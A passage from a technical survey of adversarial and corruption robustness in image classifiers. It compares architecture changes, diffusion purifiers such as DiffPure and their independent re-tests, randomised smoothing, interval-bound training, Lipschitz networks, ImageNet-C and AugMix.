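Even the ten-step results do not show which design is better, because the three models also differ in size (about 7 billion, 3 billion and 0.5 billion weights), training data and how they produce movements. Trinh and colleagues argue that RD-VLA's repeated layers cause its weakness, but concede that testing one model per design cannot separate these factors. Two other tests came closer to a controlled experiment because each compared versions of a single model. Switching off DeepThinkVLA's written plan made no detectable difference under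 noise, and running RD-VLA's loop eight times instead of 12 barely changed how much it amplified an attack.

### Costs and the size of the gains

Changing a model's architecture usually requires retraining it, which for a robust model includes adversarial training. Searching automatically for a robust design takes even more computation. Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, cite a search on CIFAR-10 that took about 14 days. They instead searched for an accurate network and then trained it adversarially, which was about five times faster overall. Despite the paper's title, this method belongs to the training stage. Both methods reached 46% robust accuracy under PGD, but accuracy on clean images was 82.8% with the faster method and 93.2% with the robust search.

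Computation per prediction can rise or fall, and the number of weights is a poor guide to it. In Huang and colleagues' WideResNet, a typical layer in the first stage has a sixteenth as many weights as one in the last but applies them at 16 times as many positions, so the two need equal computation. By this calculation, the best of the 125 designs has half the weights of the standard network but needs about 14% more computation. Narrowing the last stage to two-fifths of its width, which Huang and colleagues found equally robust, cuts computation by more than a quarter.

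Three of the studies also changed the training or the data for the same network, which allows a comparison under AutoAttack.

| Study and network | Gain from architecture | Gain from training and data |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 points (new proportions) | 11.8 points (500,000 extra images with self-training) |
| Peng and colleagues, largest WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 points (all changes) | 14.8 points (a million generated images and a matching recipe) |
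| Singh and colleagues, ViT-S, ImageNet | 2.6 points (convolutional stem) | 12.2 points (pre-training, heavy augmentation, longer training) |

Architecture mattered more for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where Peng and colleagues' combined changes added 9.2 points. Replacing a fast form of adversarial training with the standard one added at least eight. But ResNet-50 is an old design, and newer networks such as ConvNeXt already include some of the improvements. A developer training a network from scratch has good reason to choose a smooth activation function and a convolutional stem, which add almost nothing to its size. A gain of one or two points alone would rarely justify retraining a robust network already in use.

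## Re-tests of defences that clean or check inputs

A developer can add a defence that cleans or checks each image before a trained classifier labels it. This needs no retraining, works with a downloaded model, and often lowers clean accuracy by only a few percentage points. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' tests but much worse when other researchers attacked them.

### Defences for a finished classifier

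The simplest defences transform the image. JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice, and may remove the attacker's changes too. BaRT applies a random selection of blurs, noise and colour shifts. Other defences add only random noise, as randomised smoothing does to obtain a proof of robustness.

Purifiers redraw the image with a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic pictures. Detectors leave the image unchanged and reject it if it looks altered. Defences that adapt at prediction time run a small optimisation for every input, adjusting the image or the network's internal values before the classifier makes its prediction. Many purifiers also work by optimisation, so they belong to this group too.

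### Purification with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier. It begins by mixing the incoming image *x* with random Gaussian noise *z*:

noisy image = √α × x + √(1 − α) × z

A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues stopped adding noise a tenth of the way through the model's usual schedule. At that point α is about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation roughly five times the largest change the attacker can make. The noise overwhelms the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model, which was trained only on ordinary images, fills in plausible detail.

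Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The noise also erases the object in the picture. In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

In its first tests, DiffPure with a 28-layer WideResNet had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 5.4 points higher than that of the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks that adversarial training had not prepared models for. Against slight distortions of the image's shape, a ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure scored 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for one trained on L∞ attacks. The loss of clean accuracy was larger on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 scored 67.8% with DiffPure, while the undefended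 ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues scored about 77%.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) attacked DiffPure again on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. A different group then did the same in *ADBM* (2024), which also proposes its own purifier.

| Robust accuracy of DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 28-layer WideResNet | 70-layer WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6% | 71.3% |
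| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | not reported | 45.8% |

Nie et al. and Lee and Kim each used 512 test images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so chance cannot explain a fall of 20 points or more. The newest comparison, *PurSAMERE* (2026), reports 42.2% for DiffPure against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but takes the figure from earlier work.

The re-tests reversed DiffPure's lead. In Lee and Kim's comparison, adversarially trained networks of the same two architectures had 63.4% and 66.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at least 15 points more than DiffPure. The gap was wider on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where adversarial training reached 60.9% and DiffPure 34.3%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's 38.7% was about level with the 39.1% of the best of three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and its clean accuracy was nearly eight points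 higher. But the ImageNet attack on DiffPure ran for 20 steps instead of 200, and Peng and colleagues' redesigned ResNet-50 has since reached 44.1% robust accuracy with similar clean accuracy.

DiffPure's ability to defend against several types of attack has held up better in re-tests than its highest reported accuracy. *PurSAMERE* quotes earlier work in which DiffPure had an accuracy of 42.2% against L∞ attacks, 44.3% against L1 and 60.8% against L2, without being trained against any of them.

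### Why the first tests were too favourable

A defence can disrupt the gradient that most strong attacks follow without removing the input changes that fool the classifier. The attacks then fail, and the classifier looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. MeanSparse's gain under AutoAttack was an example.

DiffPure's gradient is hard to compute partly because the defence runs many denoising steps. Computing the exact gradient requires keeping every step in memory, which soon exceeds what a processor holds. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation numerically, but numerical errors can make the result inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead approximated the denoising process with a shorter one whose gradient they could compute directly. Under the same type of attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy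 was 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used the shorter process.

Randomness also hides the gradient. The purifier draws new noise on each run, so a change that fools one run may fail on the next, and the attacker has to average over many runs. AutoAttack is usually stronger than plain PGD against ordinary networks, but this randomness made it less effective against DiffPure. It left DiffPure's accuracy at 63.6%, while plain PGD with averaging left it at 46.8%.

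*PurSAMERE* also reports a test with the randomness removed, in which one diffusion purifier kept 16.8% robust accuracy and a variant with a less random denoising process kept 5.0%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise warns that randomness may mask gradients in tests of these purifiers. The randomness still gives some protection, since an outside attacker can't predict the noise either. But anyone who can submit the same image several times gets a new draw of the noise each time, and robust accuracy measured on one draw doesn't account for that.

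A weak test can also lead designers to make a defence worse. GDMP is a purifier that steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the incoming image. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with two kinds of steering, first using BPDA, the approximation purifier designers had commonly used, and then using a more direct gradient.

| GDMP version, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | With the direct gradient |
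|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Steering by pixel differences | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Steering by structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA, steering appeared to improve clean accuracy at no cost in robustness. In fact it had preserved the attack along with the picture.

Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained network can make it less robust. Nie and colleagues reported that the two together were more robust than either alone, but in Lee and Kim's test, putting a diffusion purifier in front of such a network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise.

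### The record of earlier re-tests

The same pattern appeared years before diffusion purifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference, all claimed but not proven to withstand white-box attacks. They completely defeated six of the seven that relied on masked gradients and partly defeated the other. The remaining two, both forms of adversarial training, held. One of the defeated defences was PixelDefend, an early purifier with 95% clean accuracy and 9% robust accuracy, according to Nie and colleagues' summary.

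Many researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen published defences they tested, even though most of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the effort put into it, and inventors have little reason to look for a stronger one once theirs has failed.

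Defences that adapt at prediction time did no better. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None was significantly more robust than a static model, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect. Lee and Kim give the example of SODEF, which adds a stage designed to pull the network's features back to a stable point. The underlying adversarially trained network had 53.7% robust accuracy. SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8% when the attack used the adjoint method, but when the attack used the full gradient, robust accuracy was only 49.3%, about four points lower than without SODEF.

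### Whether detecting attacks is easier than resisting them

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. This casts doubt on the intuition that recognising that an image has been tampered with is easier than working out what it originally showed.

A classifier with a detector that is robust on an image up to a distance ε can be converted, without extra training data, into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 without a detector. Here, the original classifier is robust if it accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. To label an input, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it until the detector accepts one, and returns that image's label. If the input is within ε/2 of the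 unaltered image, the search must succeed, because the unaltered image is among the candidates. The accepted image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the unaltered one, so its label must be correct.

Nobody could run this search, because there are far too many candidate images, but the proof is useful for judging claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply an impractically slow classifier with 90% at 8/255. After years of work on adversarial training, the best classifier on the leaderboard has 73.7% at 8/255. Tramèr found that the results claimed for most of the published detectors he checked implied a similarly large improvement, so their tests probably contained errors.

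The proof does not rule out detectors, and a fast one might exist even if the matching classifier is too slow to use. It would not be surprising if a detector performed about as well at 8/255 as good classifiers do at 4/255. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 can be turned into a detector at ε, again by an impractical search.

### Two recent claims

In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise to each image and then smoothing it repeatedly with a bilateral filter (*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*). This filter averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives more weight to those of similar colour, which preserves edges. The network is also trained on images treated this way, rather than having the treatment added to a finished classifier, so part of any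 gain comes from training.

On CIFAR-10, the filter and noise raised an adversarially trained 28-layer WideResNet's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.4% to 73.1%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. A version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise lowered robust accuracy to 70.9%. This is still a gain of 6.5 points, although Stalder and colleagues' networks without the filter were somewhat weaker than the published ones they tried to reproduce. Their largest network reached 74.3%, which they present as 0.6 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' record. Under the averaging attack it reached 73.0%, slightly below the record, and its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower.

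The method looks weaker without adversarial training. On a small network, the best version of the filter had 47.3% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack, nearly matching a fast form of adversarial training. Under a longer attack that averaged over two draws of the noise, the filter's accuracy fell to 30.8%, while the adversarially trained network kept 40.3%. Two draws is a modest number, since Lee and Kim used 20.

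Stalder and colleagues built an attack tailored to their own defence, which follows the gradient through the filter but leaves out the noise. At the usual budget, the defence still added at least 5.5 points against every attack they tried on the adversarially trained networks. At larger budgets, its advantage mostly disappeared under the tailored attack, and they suspect that gradient masking had produced that advantage.

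*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts a randomised set of four small filters in front of an unchanged classifier. It trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes a change fitted to one filter less likely to work on the others. On ImageNet at 4/255, four networks kept 48% to 55% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when the attack averaged over the filters. The higher figures that Guesmi and Shafique emphasise, up to 61%, come from attacks that also used BPDA. DRIFT's filters have usable gradients, so BPDA's gradient approximation was unnecessary and evidently weakened the attack.

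Even the lower figures need confirmation. Guesmi and Shafique list 3.1% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet, whereas Peng and colleagues measured 35.0% for a similar network at the same budget, so the first baseline is probably faulty. The DiffPure results listed under AutoAttack are identical to those Nie and colleagues published, which suggests that nobody ran the attack again. One network protected by JPEG compression scores 63.0% on clean images and 74.1% under attack, which should not happen if both figures cover the same images. Many of the percentages are exact multiples of 1/189, so the test set may have held only 189 images.

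DRIFT's design is another reason for caution. Its robust accuracy under adaptive PGD on ResNet was 53.8% with the parts of the training loss that make the gradients disagree, and 3.7% without them. Nearly all of the measured protection therefore depends on making the attacker's search harder. Guesmi and Shafique checked that the gradients are accurate and the loss surface is smooth near each image. These checks make the crudest kinds of masking unlikely, but they don't show that a better search would fail.

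No independent re-test of either defence appears to have been published. Given the results of earlier re-tests, the gain from the noise and bilateral filter is the more believable, because that defence starts from adversarially trained networks and its gain survived an attack designed to avoid gradient masking.

Testing standards remain uneven. *MANI-Pure* (2025), another diffusion purifier, was tested with ten steps of PGD, compared with Lee and Kim's 200. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such purifiers and cites work in which PGD with averaging was more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with exact gradients, for its comparison with adversarial training. Purifiers that run an optimisation for each image are especially easy to test badly. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) found that attacks can severely inflate measured robustness if they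 don't follow the gradient correctly through that optimisation.

### Weaker attackers and computation per prediction

All of these re-tests assume an attacker who knows the defence in detail, but many real attackers don't. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests, a transformer protected by JPEG compression classified 35.5% of images correctly when the attacker used PGD without knowing about the compression, and none when the attacker took it into account. Lee and Kim's improved purifier scored 89.4% under Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, and 55.8% under the strongest attack they tried. These defences can also help when nobody is attacking. Stalder and colleagues' small network scored 31.9% on images with heavy random noise, and 60.3% when they trained and ran it with the bilateral filter alone. DiffPure, however, is sensitive to colour, and Nie and colleagues say it can't defend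 against colour-related corruptions.

This is a fair argument for using filters that need little compute on a service whose attackers are mostly unskilled. It is weaker for a defence built from public parts, since an attacker can download the same purifier and test attacks on it. A defender who relies on secrecy also cannot measure how long the secret will last.

Some filters add very little computation. Stalder and colleagues count 3.6 million floating-point operations for ten passes of the bilateral filter on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10.5 billion for the 28-layer WideResNet. Even 80 passes add about 0.3%. Guesmi and Shafique timed DRIFT at 0.4 milliseconds per ImageNet image.

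In the same comparison, DiffPure took 17 seconds per picture and about 7 gigabytes of memory at the noise level Nie and colleagues used for ImageNet. At that speed, a service that handles a million pictures a day one at a time would need about 200 processors running around the clock. Adding less noise shortens the process, since the time is proportional to the number of denoising steps, but it also removes less of the attack. Lee and Kim's purifier cleans each CIFAR-10 image in eight rounds totalling 470 denoising steps and repeats this ten times for a vote, so it takes 4,700 steps where DiffPure takes about 100. It gains nine points of robust accuracy over DiffPure on the 28-layer network but remains behind adversarial training, which adds no computation to a prediction.

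## Guarantees proved for individual predictions

A certificate proves that a model gives the same answer on every input within distance *R* of a given input *x*, measured in a chosen norm. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better attack might succeed.

The guarantee covers the stability of the answer, not its correctness. A model that always answers "cat" is perfectly stable, so researchers count an image towards certified accuracy only if the answer is also right. Nobody knows the right answer once the model is in use, but the certificate is still useful. If an attacker altered a photograph by less than *R* before sending it, the original lies within *R* of the altered version, so the model would have given the original the same answer.

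### Randomised smoothing

The certificate in randomised smoothing comes from its vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change within an L2 radius of

R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. On a noisy copy, the classifier gives the most common answer, A, with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

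The proof covers the worst case for a classifier that answers A on 90% of the noisy copies. The copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between A and the other answers is flat and at right angles to the direction of the change. If 90% of the cloud is on the A side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the cloud crosses the boundary and the vote can change. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds for networks of any size.

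Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as A.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how often the answer is A.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus this limit for p_B.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

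The certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. In the example, the certified radius is 0.63 if A wins 90,000 of 100,000 copies, but 0.38 if it wins 90 of 100. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the picture, and using 100 took 0.15 seconds. But with 100 copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary images because no answer was far enough ahead in the vote. An attacker can cause many more abstentions by choosing a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote almost tied, because the certificate only rules out a switch to another answer.

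More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. With σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ at 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%. They had to train the network on noisy images, since an ordinary classifier rarely recognises what they show.

### Removing the noise before the vote

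A diffusion model can replace that training. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed each noisy copy through a downloaded diffusion model and then a downloaded classifier. They ran only one denoising step, whereas DiffPure, which offers no guarantee, runs many. The classifiers did better after one step than after several, probably because each further step adds new noise and destroys information about the picture.

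On ImageNet, this method reached 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The best earlier certified accuracy was 57.0%. Part of the gain came from a better classifier, which had 305 million weights and used extra training data. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, the method reached 63.0% certified accuracy, slightly below the 63.4% of an earlier network that was trained for smoothing and also used extra data. The method's clean accuracy was eight points higher than that network's, at 88.1%. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 65.5% and clean accuracy to 91.2%. Specially trained classifiers still had higher certified accuracy at large radii, with 23.4% against 13.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 3.

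Denoisers sometimes add false details that change what a picture shows. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to find such pictures and leaves them out of fine-tuning. The method updates only about 1% of the classifier's weights, and Jang reports higher certified accuracy than other denoising methods at every radius.

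### Fitting the noise to the image

No single noise level suits every image, because some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and could have a large certified radius, while others are recognisable only under light noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to choose the level for each image. The guarantee remains valid if this choice stays the same throughout the certified region, so Sun and colleagues smooth the second model too and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, one for the prediction and one for the noise level. A certificate on CIFAR-10 takes about 23 seconds, compared with 14 for ordinary smoothing.

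Sun and colleagues report gains of 16% to 20% on CIFAR-10 at medium radii, but over an earlier method that also varied the noise. At a radius of 0.75, their method raised certified accuracy from 28.5% to 34.2%, while a fixed σ of 0.25 gave 35.3% without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 was better at every radius they list up to 1.5 but certified no predictions at 2.0, where their method reached 17.0%. Fixing the noise level is therefore the better choice when the developer knows which radius matters, while varying it helps when a service needs some guarantee over a wide range of radii.

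*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise from pixel to pixel instead. The certified region then extends further in directions with more noise, and the radius that holds in every direction depends on the pixel with the least noise. The paper reports improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. This figure is also relative, so a rise from 5% to 14% would count as a 180% improvement.

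### Smoothing without a certificate

Developers can also use the noise and averaging without computing a guarantee. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) did this with models that predict where another vehicle will go next. They averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of the vehicle's recent path and measured the average distance between predicted and actual positions. They left guarantees to future work, so their results are the same kind of evidence as those of any other attack test.

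On recordings from German roundabouts, a model called Trajectron++ had an average error of 0.12 metres. An attacker who could shift the path by up to 0.25 metres raised this to 4.99 metres. Smoothing reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres, but nearly tripled the error on ordinary traffic, to 0.34 metres. This contradicts Schumann and colleagues' general claim that smoothing does not compromise accuracy on ordinary traffic. For a second model, ADAPT, smoothing reduced both errors when the researchers added noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration, instead of its positions.

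One result suggests that the attack was too weak. On data from a driving simulator, the smoothed ADAPT had an error of 1.56 metres when the attacker's limit was 0.5 metres, but 1.43 metres when the limit was 1 metre. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so an attack that found the worst change would cause at least as much error under the larger limit.

### Training on interval bounds

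Certified training produces networks whose worst case a computer can check without sampling. The basic technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each input value with the range an attacker could move it through, then works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose an attacker can move an input *x* anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network has two neurons:

first = max(0, x)

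second = max(0, −x)

score = 1.5 − first − second

A positive score means "cat". Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so IBP places the score between −0.5 and 1.5 and cannot rule out a change of answer. The actual score never falls below 0.5, because the two neurons are never active together. IBP doesn't account for this because it treats their ranges as independent.

A more exact verifier splits the problem into cases. When *x* is positive the second neuron is off, and when *x* is negative the first is off, so in both cases the score is at least 0.5. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

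IBP training puts the worst end of the calculated range into the loss. Training can then lower the loss by making the network more robust or merely by making it easier to bound. Removing the second neuron in the example would raise the lower bound to 0.5, but the network could no longer respond to negative values of *x*. In real networks, IBP training similarly switches off many neurons to tighten the bounds. The excess width also grows exponentially with depth, so training has to constrain the weights severely. Training on bounds therefore lowers clean accuracy.

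*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained the same seven-layer network with each of the main methods and checked the results with the same verifier. The undefended network had 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 2/255 | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
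| IBP | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 8/255 | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

The zeros for adversarial training mean that the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, not that those networks are fragile. For the other networks, the true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns, which differ by at most about three points.

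MTL-IBP averages the loss on an attacked image with the loss from the bounds. At 2/255, the bounds receive 1% of the weight, and clean accuracy is 11 points higher than with IBP alone. At 8/255, they need half the weight, and clean accuracy is 37 points lower than the undefended network's. Mao and colleagues also found that much of the apparent progress since IBP came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. At 8/255, a well-tuned IBP network has almost the same certified accuracy as MTL-IBP, though lower clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues appear to have tuned the methods on the same images they used to measure the results, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

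The gain at 2/255 depends on a slow verifier, which took about 27 seconds per image on average. With interval bounds alone, Mao and colleagues could certify 54.2% of images for the IBP network but only 0.6% for the MTL-IBP network.

### Limiting sensitivity by construction

A Lipschitz network's architecture limits its sensitivity to changes in the input. Designers restrict every layer so that it cannot increase the L2 distance between two inputs, for example by using only matrices that rotate or shrink their inputs. ReLU doesn't increase distances either. So if two images are 0.5 apart, their lists of class scores are at most 0.5 apart.

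An attacker can lower the highest score while raising the second highest, so the difference between them can shrink by up to √2 times the change in the image. The certified radius is then

R = (highest score − second highest score) / √2

Scores of 1.2 and 0.5 give a radius of 0.7 / 1.41, or about 0.49. One ordinary run of the network produces the answer and the certificate, without sampling or statistical error.

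Multiplying the limits on how much each layer can amplify a change works poorly on an ordinary network. If ten layers can each double a change, the combined limit is 1,024, even if no single change is doubled by all ten. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that such bounds tend to be very loose. Building the limit into each layer prevents this growth, but it also stops the network from reacting sharply where two classes lie close together. Cohen and colleagues certified more images with smoothing than with a Lipschitz method from 2018, although that comparison is too old to rank current designs.

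Smoothing imposes a similar limit without changing the architecture. For any network, the probability of an answer, once transformed by Φ⁻¹, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image.

### Comparing the three methods

Certificates in different norms can overlap. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.43, so a certificate for an L2 radius of 0.5 also covers every L∞ change of up to 2/255. This makes the first two rows of the table roughly comparable. Rows marked with an asterisk cannot be compared with the others because they use a different task, use a much larger L∞ budget, or lack a common test.

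| Method and stage | Task and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing (post-processing) | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 88.1% | 63.0% | None beyond the downloaded models | 100,000 runs, about 2 minutes with certificate |
| MTL-IBP (training) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 78.8% | 64.4% | About 10 hours on one processor | One run, plus about 27 seconds for a certificate |
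| MTL-IBP (training)* | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 54.3% | 35.4% | About 6 hours on one processor | One run, plus about 6 seconds for a certificate |
| Denoised smoothing (post-processing)* | ImageNet, L2 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | None beyond the downloaded models | 10,000 runs with certificate |
| Lipschitz network (architecture)* | L2, radius from the scores | – | – | Each layer kept within its limit | One run, including the certificate |

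Mao and colleagues conclude that training on bounds is better than smoothing for L∞ changes. They compare it with a smoothing method by Lyu and colleagues that certified 52.0% of images at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255. The conclusion is doubtful at 2/255, because Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned smoothing model certified 65.5% at an L2 radius of 0.5, which guarantees at least 65.5% at 2/255. Its clean accuracy was also 12 points higher than MTL-IBP's. However, it used outside data and had over ten times as many weights, so the methods themselves may be about equal. The smoothing figures are also less certain, since Sun and colleagues measured 57.0% instead of 63.0% for the version without fine-tuning, using a tenth as many noisy copies.

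At 8/255, training on bounds is clearly better than smoothing. That budget corresponds to an L2 distance of 1.74, and every smoothed CIFAR-10 model in Sun and colleagues' main comparison certified fewer than 9% of images at a radius of 1.75.

### Small radii and lasting guarantees

Critics object that certified radii are too small to matter. On an ImageNet picture, an L2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change 1,000 values by only about 4/255 each, or every value by a third of one brightness step. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that turns black into white has an L2 size of about 35, seventy times the certified radius. Fog, rotation and a different camera also change the picture by far more than the radius allows. A certificate for small pixel changes is therefore no evidence that a driving system can cope with a sticker on a road sign.

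The objection is a sound warning about what certificates cover, but it doesn't remove their main advantage. Researchers have repeatedly lowered the robust accuracy of published defences by finding better attacks. Apart from the small statistical allowance, no new attack can lower Cohen and colleagues' 49% unless the proof or the code contains an error. A better verifier or a larger sample can only raise such a figure. This stability matters most for a system that will stay in service for years without retraining.

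For L∞ changes of 8/255, networks trained for the guarantee are less accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, the best adversarially trained network had 79.0% clean accuracy and 42.5% accuracy under attack, while the MTL-IBP network had 54.3% and 36.0%. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 35.4%, so it would become the safer choice only if a new attack lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by more than seven points.

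## Tests on corrupted and naturally shifted images

Researchers test models without an attacker either by using software to imitate common corruptions in existing test images or by collecting new photographs to look for natural distribution shifts.

### ImageNet-C and its error score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, altered contrast and JPEG compression. The paper discourages training on them because networks trained on one kind of blur often fail on others.

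Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Suppose a model misclassifies 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of foggy images as the fog thickens, and AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The model's corruption error for fog is the ratio of the two sums, 250/350, or 71%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this ratio over all 15 corruptions. It measures error relative to AlexNet's, not the share of images the model gets wrong, so it can exceed 100%.

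ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, compared with 100% for AlexNet by definition. Most of this improvement reflects better overall accuracy, since ResNet-50's clean error was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how far each network's accuracy fell from its clean level, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

### AugMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in *AugMix* (2019), alters each training image in three steps:

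1. Make three copies and apply one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours.
2. Average the three copies, using random weights.
3. Average the result with the original image, again using a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, but the average stays closer to the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that resemble the test corruptions, such as blurring and changing the contrast.

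AugMix also changes the loss, so it belongs partly to the training stage. The network processes the original image *x* and two independently mixed versions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the loss penalises differences between its three answers:

AugMix loss = L(f(x), y) + λ × JS( f(x), f(x₁), f(x₂) )

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence between each of the three sets of class probabilities and their mean. λ is the weight of the penalty.

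On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6% to 68.4%, and error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix lowered the average error of four architectures from 29.0% to 12.5%, with clean error almost unchanged at about 5%.

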